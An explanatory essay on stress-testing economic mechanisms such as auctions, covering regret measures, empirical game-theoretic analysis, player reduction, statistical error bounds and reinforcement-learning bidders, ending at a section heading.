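# Testing mechanisms against learning agents: empirical game-theoretic analysis, regret estimation and automated mechanism design

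## What is a mechanism, and what does it mean to stress-test one?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that deals with writing rules for people who will use them to their own advantage. A mechanism is a set of rules that maps participants' reports or actions to an outcome and, often, to payments. An auction, for example, maps bids to a winner and a price. Voting rules and systems that assign children to schools are also mechanisms. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* treats elections, markets, auctions and government policy as versions of one problem, in which many people hold private preferences and the rules have to turn these into a single decision.

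A participant's type is their private information, usually what each outcome is worth to them. The designer cannot see it, so the rules can only use what participants report, and a participant may gain from a misreport, which is a report that differs from their true type. Nisan gives the example of a voter who ranks candidate a over b over c and knows that a has no chance. Voting for b, which may keep c out, serves this voter better than voting honestly. Writing the voting rule more carefully does not solve this problem. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and no voter can ever manipulate it, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite always wins. Some auctions use payments to remove the incentive to misreport.

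Stress-testing a mechanism means taking the participant's side and searching for behaviour that benefits them more than the behaviour the designer intended. A person can do this with a short list of trial bids, but an algorithm that learns by playing can search on a much larger scale. Many mechanisms in use would fail such a test. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) note in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* that most real-world auctions make winners pay what they bid, and that the US Treasury has sold bills this way since 1929. There are reasons to accept such rules, since they are easy to explain, while the standard truthful auction for bundles of goods requires a bid on every bundle. So it is often more useful to ask how much a participant can gain by misreporting than whether they can gain at all.

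### Two bidders and one item

Suppose two bidders want one item. Each bidder's type is the item's value to that bidder. The values are independent and uniform on [0,1], and each bidder knows only their own. One bidder values the item at 0.8.

In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.8 and the rival bids truthfully. A bid of b then wins with probability b and leaves a profit of 0.8 − b, so the average profit is (0.8 − b)b. Bidding the true value of 0.8 wins 80% of the time but earns nothing. The best bid is 0.4, which wins only 40% of the time but earns 0.16 on average.

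In game theory, a strategy is a plan for what to report given one's type, such as "bid your value" or "bid half your value". A deviation is a change of strategy by one participant while the others keep theirs; a joint change by several participants is a coalition deviation. A best response is the strategy that gives a participant the highest payoff, given what the others do. In this example, the best response to a truthful rival is to bid half one's value. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no participant can gain by deviating alone.

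Truthful bidding by both bidders is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the first-price auction, but it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value. Against a rival who does so, a bid b of up to 0.5 wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with value 0.8 expects to earn 2b(0.8 − b), which again peaks at b = 0.4. For any other value v, the same calculation gives a peak at v/2. To play this equilibrium, a bidder needs to know how values are distributed and how the rival behaves.

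In a second-price auction, the higher bid still wins, but the winner pays the loser's bid. The economist William Vickrey showed that bidders now do best by bidding their true values, and Nisan gives a short proof. The bidder with value 0.8 cannot change her rival's bid, r. Her own bid determines only whether she buys at that price.

- If r is below 0.8, the truthful bid buys and earns 0.8 − r. Any other bid above r earns the same, and any bid below r earns nothing.
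- If r is above 0.8, the truthful bid loses and earns nothing. Any bid high enough to win buys the item for more than it is worth.
- If r is exactly 0.8, every bid earns nothing.

The argument doesn't depend on the uniform distribution or on the rival being truthful or even sensible. A mechanism is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if truthful reporting is best for every participant whatever the others report. This is a much stronger property than having a truthful Nash equilibrium, which only requires truthful reporting to be best when the others are truthful too.

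### Regret, in three senses

Regret puts a number on the temptation to deviate. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define the regret of participant i, when everyone plays the strategies s, as

regretᵢ(s) = max over s′ᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is participant i's payoff, sᵢ is i's strategy, s₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies, and s′ᵢ ranges over all the strategies available to i. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if every participant has zero regret, and an ε-Nash equilibrium if nobody's regret exceeds some small ε. For the bidder with value 0.8 facing a truthful rival, the regret from bidding truthfully is 0.16 in the first-price auction and 0 in the second-price auction.

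Measuring regret makes it possible to compare auctions that are not truthful. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) observes that a first-price auction seems worse than a second-price auction in which the seller also sets a minimum price at half the highest bid, although neither is truthful. The two-bidder example supports this. With that minimum price, the best bid for a bidder with a value of 0.8 is 0.64, which earns 0.256, while bidding truthfully earns 0.24. The regret of bidding truthfully is therefore 0.016, a tenth of what it is in the first-price auction.

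The 0.16 is an average over what the rival might bid. Our bidder had to choose one bid without knowing r. Ex-post regret is the most a participant could gain by misreporting when the others' reports are known and fixed. Had she known that r was 0.3, she could have bid a hair above it and gained almost 0.5. In general her ex-post regret in the first-price auction is 0.8 − r when r is below 0.8, and zero otherwise. Averaged over r, this comes to 0.32, twice the earlier figure. The two calculations differ only in the order of two operations:

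- Regret averaged over the others' types: max over b of E[u(b, r) − u(v, r)]
- Expected ex-post regret: E[max over b of (u(b, r) − u(v, r))]

Here v is the true value, u is the payoff from a bid against r, and E is the average over r. Taking the maximum inside the average lets the misreport change with each r, so the result is never smaller than with the maximum outside, where the same misreport must be used against all rivals.

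Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, who train neural networks to act as auctions, use expected ex-post regret and average over the bidder's own value as well. Provided every combination of values can occur, they note, an auction is strategyproof exactly when this quantity is zero for every bidder. Balcan and colleagues keep the maximum outside the average and then take the worst case over the bidder's own type. They leave worst-case ex-post regret alone, because it does not depend on how types are distributed and samples from the distribution cannot pin it down. The choice matters a good deal, even for the same first-price auction with the same truthful rival:

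| Measure | Where it appears | Regret of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the rival's value, own value 0.8 | Feng and colleagues, for one advertiser | 0.16 |
| Averaged over the rival's value, at the worst own value (1) | Balcan and colleagues | 0.25 |
| Ex-post, averaged over both values | Dütting and colleagues | about 0.17 |
| Ex-post, at the worst pair of values (1 and 0) | the worst-case standard | 1 |

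Confusingly, "regret" is also used to describe learning algorithms. A no-regret learner is an algorithm for repeated play whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Its regret after T rounds is the total that the best fixed action would have earned minus the total that the algorithm earned. If such a learner has a value of 0.8 and bids in a long run of first-price auctions against truthful rivals, its bid will drift towards 0.4 and its regret per round will go to zero. The regret of truthful bidding in that auction is still 0.16. The learner's success is evidence against the auction's truthfulness, since it came from giving up the truthful bid.

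Feng and colleagues use regret in both senses. Their test bidder splits each batch of auctions into blocks, bidding its true value in one and alternatives chosen by a learning algorithm in the others. It estimates the regret of truthful bidding as the largest difference in average payoff between an alternative and the true value. The learning algorithm's regret per round measures how far this estimate is from the actual regret of truthful bidding.

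### What a weak search reports

So far the maximum has been over every possible bid, but a tester has to choose which bids to try. If one tester of the first-price auction tries only 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the payoffs are 0.12, 0.07 and 0, so the tester reports a regret of 0.12, a quarter below the true 0.16. Another tester suspects that bidders may exaggerate and tries only bids of 0.8 and above. None of these earns more than bidding truthfully, so the tester reports a regret of 0, and the first-price auction looks as truthful as the second-price one.

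A search over evenly spaced trial bids can still miss a profitable bid. Balcan and colleagues give an example with a first-price auction, a bidder of value 1 and trial bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When the rival's bids in the sample are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best trial bid gains 0.25 on average and the best possible bid just under 0.3, which is a tolerable error. In their other sample, the rival's bids all lie between 0.775 and 0.85. A bid just above 0.85 would win every time and gain almost 0.15. Trial bids up to 0.75 never win, and the trial bid of 1 wins but earns nothing, so the search finds no gain. Payoffs in auctions jump at the point where a bid starts to win, and a grid may have no trial bid just above that point. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* proves a bound on how much a fine enough grid can miss, provided that bidders' values do not bunch too tightly.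 The upper bound on regret requires both this theorem and the search.

Finding a profitable deviation establishes far more than failing to find one, and this asymmetry is central to testing mechanisms. One correctly measured profitable deviation, such as a bid of 0.7 that earns 0.07 where the truthful bid earns 0, refutes the claim of truthfulness, however poor the rest of the search was. A failed search gives only a lower bound on regret, because the best gain among the bids tried cannot exceed the best gain among all bids. For the tester who tried only high bids, that bound is zero, which adds no information because regret is never negative.

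Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, study mechanisms in which each type is one number and the tester can submit bids but cannot see the code. A classical result of Roger Myerson says that payments can make such a mechanism strategyproof exactly when raising one's own bid, with the others' bids fixed, never reduces what one gets. A violation is a pair of bid combinations, differing in one participant's bid, in which the higher bid gets less. Milionis and Pires prove, for bids that are either 0 or 1, that a tester that must never reject a mechanism meeting Myerson's condition cannot reject until it has seen both combinations in such a pair. The proof takes any set of answers with no violating pair and fills in every untried combination by serving those who bid 1 and not those who bid 0. The result is an allocation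 rule that meets Myerson's condition and agrees with everything the tester saw.

Ruling out every violation of strategyproofness is impractical at scale because it takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries for n participants, which is more than a billion for thirty participants. Milionis and Pires therefore test whether a mechanism is far from every strategyproof one, meaning that at least a fraction ε of its outputs would have to change to make it strategyproof. This weaker test takes roughly n/ε queries. They note that the fraction of faulty outputs doesn't measure how much a participant can gain by misreporting. One wrong price can make a misreport very profitable, even if correcting that price would make the mechanism strategyproof.

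The words "correctly measured" matter too. In the second-price auction, a bid of 0.7 earns on average 0.005 less than the truthful bid. If a tester runs each bid in its own batch of a hundred auctions, 0.7 will come out ahead nearly half the time, because chance differences between the batches are several times larger than 0.005. In a simulator, the tester can easily remove this false gain by playing both bids against the same rivals' bids. In a live market, the tester cannot run the same auction twice and so needs many more auctions.

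### What a proof covers and what a test covers

Vickrey's proof covers every bid, including those no tester would think of, but it assumes a single sale, a bidder who knows her own value, and a price rule that ignores her bid. Real systems break these assumptions in ways that are easy to overlook. Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions*, consider a seller who sets the minimum price from the distribution of buyers' bids. If the minimum price were fixed, a buyer would do best to bid her true value. But a buyer who knows how the seller sets it has a reason to bid low, because low bids bring it down. *Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss* (2019) points out that two auctions that are each truthful alone may not be truthful when combined. In online advertising, for example, the winner of one auction often goes on to compete in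 another. In both cases the theorem still holds, but for a different mechanism from the one that is running.

A test, by contrast, covers only some strategies, but it can try them in the system as it runs, including its unusual pricing rules and chains of auctions. The tester doesn't need to know which assumption has failed. Testing in a simulator loses part of this advantage because, as Wellman and colleagues stress in their survey of games estimated from simulation, a simulator is itself a model and may only approximate the situation of interest. A profitable deviation in a simulator shows that the simulated mechanism is not truthful, but the same deviation may not be profitable in the real one.

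This has become a practical concern because software now does much of the bidding, and increasingly the negotiating, on people's behalf. Software can try thousands of bids where a person would try three, so it is more likely to find a profitable misreport if one exists. Advertisers who rely on such software usually cannot inspect the auction, since its code may be split between several companies. Black-box testing of the kind that Feng and colleagues propose is one of the few checks available to them.

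A user may also gain by misinforming a delegate, meaning a software agent that acts for the user. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) proves, under a technical assumption, that truthful auctions stop being truthful for advertisers once automated bidders act for two or more advertisers with budgets or cost targets. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) presents a bidding algorithm that limits this gain. Over T auctions, a buyer who misstates her value to the algorithm gains at most an amount of order √T in total, so the gain per auction shrinks towards zero as T grows.

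## How does a simulator become a game that can be solved?

A little algebra was enough to find the best bid when two bidders wanted one item. If the same bidders meet in a series of auctions, and can base each bid on what happened in the earlier ones, a strategy has to cover every possible history. Outside special cases, nobody has a formula for what such a strategy earns. An analyst can still write a program that takes one strategy per bidder, runs the auctions, and returns what each bidder earned in that run.

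Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) turns a program like this into a game that standard methods can solve. The product is an empirical game, a game model whose payoffs come from simulation and which covers only a limited set of strategies. The work goes round in a loop:

1. Choose a few strategies for each participant, usually rules of thumb with one or two adjustable numbers. Someone testing a mechanism would include the behaviour the designer intended.
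2. Simulate. A profile is a combination of strategies, one per participant. Each profile needs many runs, because the participants' values and other chance events differ from run to run.
3. Average each participant's payoffs over the runs of a profile and enter the averages in a payoff table.
4. Solve the table for Nash equilibria.
5. Check each solution against single deviations, simulating any that the table lacks.
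6. Add new strategies, by hand or with a learning algorithm, and return to step 2.

*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) applies the loop to a network-routing protocol. It recommends starting with the most salient strategies and using each interim solution to choose what to simulate next. The first table may be very small.

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game over a deliberately limited set of strategies to Armantier and colleagues in 2000. William Walsh estimated such a game by simulation in his 2001 dissertation, for agents bidding in an auction to form supply chains. In 2002 he and a group at IBM published the first explicit argument for finding the equilibria of simulated games, using examples with up to twenty agents and three strategies. The name "empirical game-theoretic analysis" and much of the method come from a long research programme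 at the University of Michigan under Michael Wellman. Part of it studied the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games for software traders. An empirical game of the traders' purchasing strategies helped to explain bouts of ruinous price cutting in the competition's 2003 supply-chain tournament.

### Three bidders and three goods

The survey's running example has three bidders and three goods, sold one after another in first-price auctions. In each strategy, the bidder bids a fixed fraction, called the shading factor, of a good's marginal value. The marginal value is how much the good would add to the value of what she has already won, if she won nothing more. Suppose one good is worth 50 to her and two are worth 80. Once she has won one, her marginal value for the next is 30, and with a shading factor of 0.3 she bids 9. The rule ignores the chance of buying cheaply later, but it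 has only one number to vary.

Wellman and colleagues tried factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and ran 10,000 simulations of every distinct profile. The bidders are interchangeable, so the payoffs fit in a table with one row for each thing that a bidder's two rivals might do:

| Factors of the two rivals | Payoff from 0.3 | Payoff from 0.5 | Payoff from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
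| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

We can now read regret along a row. If everyone plays 0.3, each bidder earns 51.5. A bidder who switched alone would earn 44.2 at 0.5 and 28.9 at 0.7, so regret is zero and the profile is a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. If everyone plays 0.5, a bidder can raise its payoff from 36.8 to 36.9 by switching to 0.3, so the regret is 0.1. If everyone plays 0.7, the best switch is to 0.5, which raises the payoff from 22.0 to 29.9, so the regret is 7.9.

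Elimination shows that there is no other equilibrium. A factor of 0.7 earns less than a factor of 0.5 in every row, so no bidder should use it. With 0.7 gone, only the first, second and fourth rows remain, and 0.3 beats 0.5 in all three, though by only 0.1 in the fourth. If the payoff from a single run had a standard deviation of 10, an average over 10,000 runs would have a standard error of about 0.1, so a gap that small could easily be noise.

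For larger tables, analysts need an algorithm. A common choice is replicator dynamics, which comes from models of evolution. It starts from a mixed strategy, which plays each available strategy with some probability, and repeatedly raises the probability of strategies that earn more than the average and lowers the rest. Suppose both rivals pick one of the three factors at random with equal chances. From the table, 0.3 then earns 38.8 on average, 0.5 earns 37.2 and 0.7 earns 25.5, against an overall average of 33.8. The probability of 0.7 therefore falls toward zero first, and 0.3 later displaces 0.5. In other games the procedure can cycle without settling, so analysts run it from several starting points and check the regret of each result.

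The equilibrium at 0.3 holds only among the three factors in the table, and nobody tried 0.2. To illustrate a different point, Wellman and colleagues simulated a player using 0.4 against two rivals at 0.3, and it earned 50.5. So lowering the factor from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 6.3, and going from 0.4 to 0.3 adds only 1.0. The payoff seems to be levelling off, which suggests that 0.2 would not earn much more and might earn less, but only a simulation would settle it. Sampling error aside, the regret in an empirical game is only a lower bound on the regret in the full game, as with any search over a limited set of bids.

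### Checking a solution and finding one

Three bidders with three strategies each can form 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles. In a symmetric game, where all players have the same strategies and payoffs, it matters only how many players choose each strategy and not which ones. That leaves ten profiles to simulate. In general, n players with k strategies have kⁿ profiles without symmetry and

(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

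with it. For five bidders and three factors the numbers are 243 and 21. Symmetry helps, but not for long. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, point out that a symmetric game with 15 agents and 15 strategies has over 77 million profiles. At one second per profile, the table would take more than two years.

Checking a proposed equilibrium requires simulating far fewer profiles than filling in the table. The analyst needs only the profile itself and the profiles that one participant can reach by deviating alone. If everyone plays 0.3, that is three profiles out of ten. In the game with 15 agents and 15 strategies, if everyone plays the same strategy, it is 15 out of 77 million. A mixed equilibrium requires more profiles, because the analyst must check deviations from every combination the mixture can produce, and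 the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of strategies in the mixture.

An analyst with no candidate equilibrium to check may have to simulate every profile to find an exact one, even with two players. An approximate equilibrium can take far fewer simulations, as the survey shows for two-player games with k strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The analyst picks any strategy for player 1 and finds player 2's best response by simulating all k replies. Finding player 1's best response to that reply takes another k − 1 simulations. In the resulting profile, player 2 always plays the reply, and player 1 plays the original strategy or the new best response with equal probability. Each player is best-responding with probability one half and otherwise loses at most 1, so neither player's regret exceeds 0.5. With 100 strategies each, this requires simulating 199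 of the 10,000 profiles, though a regret bound of half the payoff range is weak.

Practical search methods do better on typical games, though without such a guarantee. One method tracks the largest gain found so far from deviating from each simulated profile. At each step, it takes the profile for which this gain is smallest and simulates one of its untested deviations. If the new deviation yields a large gain, the profile's figure rises and the search moves to another profile. Once all of a profile's deviations have been tested, its figure equals its regret. Wellman and colleagues report that this method usually confirms a low-regret profile after a small fraction of the simulations.

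Testing whether truthful reporting is an equilibrium of a mechanism is easier than finding an equilibrium, because the designer has already supplied the candidate to check. The tester needs to find an equilibrium when truthfulness fails and they want to know what participants would do instead, for example to predict revenue or to compare one mechanism with another.

### Replacing many players with a few

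Player reduction shrinks the payoff table by cutting the number of players. The analyst builds a small game whose payoffs come from selected simulations of the large one, solves it, and treats its equilibria as approximate equilibria of the large game. This works only if the players are interchangeable, at least within groups such as buyers and sellers. It also needs payoffs to change smoothly as a few agents switch strategies.

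*Approximate Strategic Reasoning Through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games* (2005) introduced the older version, hierarchical reduction. Each player in the small game controls an equal share of the agents in the large one. With 25 agents and five players, each player chooses one strategy for five agents. If two players choose strategy A, one chooses B and two choose C, the payoffs come from a simulation in which ten agents play A, five play B and ten play C.

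But a deviation in the small game is a coalition deviation in the large one, because five agents switch together. Wiedenbeck and Wellman use a network example to show that this can cause errors in both directions. Agents pay to create links and benefit from being connected. If links are expensive, the large game may have an equilibrium with no links, since one agent's links would not be worth their cost. Five agents acting together might build a large enough network to justify the cost, so this would not be an equilibrium of the small game. The small game may also have a false equilibrium in which everybody pays for links. A player who stops paying withdraws five agents and the network collapses, whereas in the large game one agent could stop paying and still benefit from the network.

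Wiedenbeck and Wellman's deviation-preserving reduction fixes this by giving each player control of a single agent. From that player's point of view, the other four players stand for the remaining 24 agents, six each. Take the same choices as before, with two players on A, one on B and two on C:

| Payoff needed | Agents on A | Agents on B | Agents on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a player choosing A | 7 | 6 | 12 |
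| For the player choosing B | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| For a player choosing C | 12 | 6 | 7 |

In the first row, the player's opponents are one A, one B and two Cs. They represent six, six and twelve agents respectively, and the player's own agent brings the number playing A to seven. The payoffs for one profile of the small game come from three profiles of the large one.

The extra simulations make some of the results exact. Suppose all five players choose A and one considers switching to B. The small game takes the payoff to B from a simulation with 24 agents on A and one on B. An analyst would use the same simulation to check whether 25 agents playing A are in equilibrium. So everyone playing the same pure strategy is an equilibrium of the small game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the large game. For mixed equilibria the match is only approximate.

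Schvartzman and Wellman's study of trading strategies shows how much player reduction can shrink a game. With 14 strategies and 16 agents, the full game had 68 million profiles. Hierarchical reduction to four players cut this to 2,380. By Wiedenbeck and Wellman's formula, deviation-preserving reduction to four players would have needed 7,840, about three times as many but still a tiny fraction of the full game.

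Wiedenbeck and Wellman compared the methods on games small enough to solve in full, mostly with 12 agents and six strategies, using 250 instances for each test. For every size of hierarchical reduction, some deviation-preserving reduction needed fewer simulated profiles and produced equilibria with lower regret in the full game. In congestion games, where a facility's payoff falls as more agents choose it, they also measured the distance between the equilibrium probabilities of the reduced and full games. When the game was reduced to four players, this distance was 0.022 for deviation-preserving reduction and 0.117 for hierarchical reduction. The result was less clear in a simulated credit network, where hierarchical reduction to six players came closer to the full game's equilibria.

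The reduction can be checked against a full solution only in games that can be solved without it. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the approximation can be arbitrarily bad. They cite work on financial markets with up to 216 agents, in which Brinkman used reduced games of four or six players, then verified statistically that the regret from the reduction was small compared with the variability of the models. Such a check is the obvious safeguard, and it takes little computation. If an equilibrium of the reduced game mixes only a few strategies, the analyst can return it to the full simulator and sample deviations from it directly.

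*Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) keeps all the players and trains neural networks to predict the payoff from each deviation when the other players follow a given mixed strategy. The networks generalise from data on a tiny fraction of the strategy profiles.

### False equilibria from noisy averages

The averages in the table are estimates of the payoffs, because they come from finitely many runs. An empirical game may therefore have spurious equilibria, which are equilibria of the table but not of the underlying game. To study these, Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random sequential auctions with three bidders, four goods and factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. They tested whether each of the 27 profiles was an approximate equilibrium of the table, allowing a margin for sampling error, and compared the results with those from 10,000 runs. There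 were many spurious equilibria at 100 runs per profile, and the number fell steadily as the runs increased to 200, 500 and 1,000.

How wrong can an equilibrium be if the payoffs are slightly wrong? Suppose every payoff in the table is within e of its true average. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove two things:

- Every Nash equilibrium of the true game is a 2e-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game.
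- Every 2e-Nash equilibrium of the empirical game is a 4e-Nash equilibrium of the true game.

At a true equilibrium, no deviation gains anything. In the table, the payoff from deviating may be up to e too high and the payoff from staying put up to e too low, so a deviation can appear to gain up to 2e. This proves the first statement. Going back from the table to the true game can add another 2e in the same way, which proves the second. The same bounds hold for mixed strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of table entries, and an average of errors cannot exceed the largest one.

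An analyst who keeps every profile with regret up to 2e will therefore keep every true equilibrium, and any other profiles that remain will be close to equilibrium. In the three-bidder table, everyone playing 0.7 has a regret of 7.9, so it cannot be a true equilibrium unless some payoff is off by 3.95 or more. Everyone playing 0.3 is a true equilibrium as long as all errors are below 3.65, since the best deviation loses 7.3. Everyone playing 0.5 has a regret of only 0.1, so the analyst can rule it out only if all errors are below 0.05.

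Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the number of runs that guarantees a given e. For K payoffs and a failure probability of δ, each profile needs

m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2e²)

runs, where c is the range of payoffs that a single run can produce. The K comes from a correction for testing many averages at once, since with enough averages one of them is bound to be badly off. The payoffs within a run may depend on each other, as happens when one rainy day lowers everybody's earnings. Only the runs have to be independent.

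The three-bidder table has 18 payoffs. If single runs span 100 points and δ = 0.05, then 10,000 runs per profile guarantee an error of at most 1.8. That is enough to confirm 0.3 as an equilibrium among the three factors and to reject 0.7. Deciding whether 0.5 is an equilibrium, with e = 0.05, takes about 13 million runs per profile. Halving the error always takes four times as many runs. The number of payoffs matters much less because it enters the formula through a logarithm. A table with a million times as many payoffs would require only about three times as many runs per profile, though it would have far more profiles to run.

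Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it has to allow for payoffs that swing between the two extremes on every run. Most payoffs vary less than that. Bennett's inequality uses the variance too, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ 2 ln(2K/δ) · (c/(3e) + v/e²)

where v is the largest variance of any payoff in the table. If the standard deviation in the three-bidder auction were 10, so that v = 100, the 13 million runs would drop to about 535,000. When the variance is as large as the range allows, Bennett's bound is still only slightly worse than Hoeffding's. An analyst rarely knows v in advance and has to estimate an upper limit for it from the same runs. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2020), by three of the same authors, finds that bounds of this kind give the same guarantees with far fewer samples over a broad range of games.

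The 2019 paper also tries to avoid the correction for K altogether by using Rademacher averages. These are computed from the data by giving each run's payoffs a random plus or minus sign and measuring how large the biggest average becomes. Payoffs that move together then count almost as one. But the constants are unfavourable, so at a failure probability of 10% the method can improve on Hoeffding's inequality only in games with more than about 50 million payoffs.

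Pruning is a more practical way to save runs. The algorithm in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* begins with a small sample, computes e, and stops simulating profiles whose regret in the table exceeds 2e, since they cannot be true equilibria. It then takes a larger sample of the remaining profiles and repeats the process until the error is small enough or the budget runs out. Even if the averages in the three-bidder table were accurate only to within 3, the algorithm could drop seven of the ten profiles. It would keep simulating the three in which everyone plays 0.3, everyone plays 0.5, or two bidders play 0.5 and one plays 0.3. If the analyst also wants mixed equilibria, the algorithm drops only strategies that another strategy beats by a clear margin whatever the rivals do, as 0.5 beats 0.7 here, because a profile that is not an equilibrium itself may still occur within a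 mixture.

The analyst can also reduce the noise in the payoffs. In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, each run took seven hours of computing, and much of the variation in payoffs came from swings in consumer demand. A strategy looked better than it was if demand happened to be high when it was tested. The researchers estimated how payoffs depended on demand and adjusted each average payoff for the demand in its runs, which cut the amount of simulation they needed by up to half.

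### A guarantee of 5.63 and a regret of 0.01

Wellman and colleagues also work through an auction simple enough to solve exactly, so that they can compare the error bounds with the actual error. Two bidders with three equally likely valuations compete for two goods, each using a factor of 0.3 or 0.7. They built an empirical game from 20 runs per profile. In its only symmetric equilibrium, each bidder plays 0.3 with probability 0.35 and 0.7 otherwise.

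Payoffs in this auction span 28 points and the largest variance is 13.7. Bennett's inequality then guarantees, with 95% probability, that every payoff in the table is within about 5.63 of its true value. An exact equilibrium of the table could still have a true regret of as much as twice that, or 11.3, which is a weak bound for payoffs that span 28 points.

The analyst can also use bootstrapping, which treats the 20 recorded runs of each profile as if they were the whole population. The analyst draws 20 runs from them at random with replacement, builds a new table from the averages, and computes the regret of the original equilibrium in that table. Because some runs appear more than once and others not at all, the new table differs from the first roughly as a fresh batch of simulations would. Over 50 such tables, the mean regret was 0.24 and 95% of the values were below 0.72, while the regret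 in the true game was 0.01.

Bennett's bound is much larger than the bootstrap's figures because it has to hold for every distribution of payoffs with that range and variance, including one with a rare, enormous payoff that 20 runs would probably miss. With so few runs, the bound's range term is nearly four times as large as its variance term. The bound also covers all the payoffs at once, and the step from payoffs to regret assumes that the errors point in the most damaging directions. The bootstrap covers only one profile and uses the variation observed in the runs. Its upper figure is close to the ordinary standard error, which is about 0.83 for an average of 20 runs with a variance of 13.7. As for the 0.01, Wellman and colleagues concede that their 20 runs may have been lucky, though not extraordinarily so.

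The bootstrap carries no guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be far too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or have outliers. Suppose a deviation earns 500 in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest, for an average of 5. A sample of 20 runs will miss the big payoff 82% of the time, and the deviation will then be worth exactly zero in every resampled table, however many are drawn. This could happen in mechanisms with rare, large payoffs, such as an auction where a bid occasionally wins a whole bundle for almost nothing.

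On less extreme payoffs the bootstrap does quite well. *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* (Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, 2014) tested it on randomly generated games and on the credit-network simulator, comparing each estimate with a known answer. The true regret should fall below the bootstrap's 95% limit in 95% of cases, and it did so in between 92% and nearly 100%, depending on the type of game and the noise. The limits also tightened quickly with more data. For mixed equilibria of random games with payoffs between 0 and 100, the typical limit fell from 25.9 with 10 samples per payoff to 6.3 with 100.

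An analyst can use a bootstrap interval for a candidate profile's regret to decide when to stop simulating. The analyst sets the largest acceptable regret, say 1, and computes the interval. The candidate passes if the whole interval lies below 1 and fails if it lies above 1. If the interval contains 1, the analyst runs more simulations of the candidate and its deviations. A profile whose regret is very close to the threshold can take a great many runs to decide.

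## How does reinforcement learning search for profitable deviations?

The strategies in an empirical game often come from an analyst's list, such as bidding 30%, 50% or 70% of a good's value. A reinforcement learning program finds a strategy by trial and error, so it can find strategies that the analyst did not list. The simplest way to test a mechanism with reinforcement learning is to train one learner against rivals with fixed strategies.

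### One learner and fixed rivals

Take the auction with three bidders and three goods, sold one after another at first price. Two bidders always bid 30% of a good's marginal value, and the third is the learner. Its problem has these parts:

- The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the bidders' values, who has won what, and which good is on sale.
- An observation is the part of the state that the learner can see, such as its own values and the results so far.
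- An action is a bid.
- The reward is the good's marginal value minus the price if the learner wins, and zero if it loses.
- A policy is a rule that turns each observation into a bid, or into probabilities over bids.
- An episode is one run of all three sales.

Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) point out in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* that a policy is the same thing as a strategy in game theory. Because the rivals' policy never changes, they are part of the learner's environment, like the auction rules. A given bid in a given state always has the same chance of winning, so the learner faces a problem with only one decision-maker. If the rivals were learning too, that chance would shift during training, and what the learner found early on would become outdated.

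A common method is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the total reward from making bid a after observation o and bidding as well as it can from then on. After each sale it adjusts the estimate:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + max over a′ of Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the last good is worth 30 to the learner, which bids 9 and wins, for a reward of 21. No sales follow, so if the old estimate was 10 and α is 0.1, the new one is 11.1. In earlier sales, the maximum adds what the learner can expect to earn later. The learner can therefore discover that losing the first good is profitable if the next one will be cheap, which a bidder who always bids a fixed fraction cannot take into account. The learner usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally makes a random one to try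 alternatives. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the estimates, so experience in one situation carries over to similar ones.

After training, the tester freezes the policy and runs it in new episodes, because training favours whatever did well in the training episodes, and some of that was luck. A bidder who also bids 30% against these rivals earns 51.5. If the trained policy averages 53, the regret of bidding 30% is at least 1.5, sampling error aside. If the policy averages only 49, the search was poor, since the learner could have earned more by bidding 30% too, and the tester learns nothing about regret.

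### Letting the rivals respond

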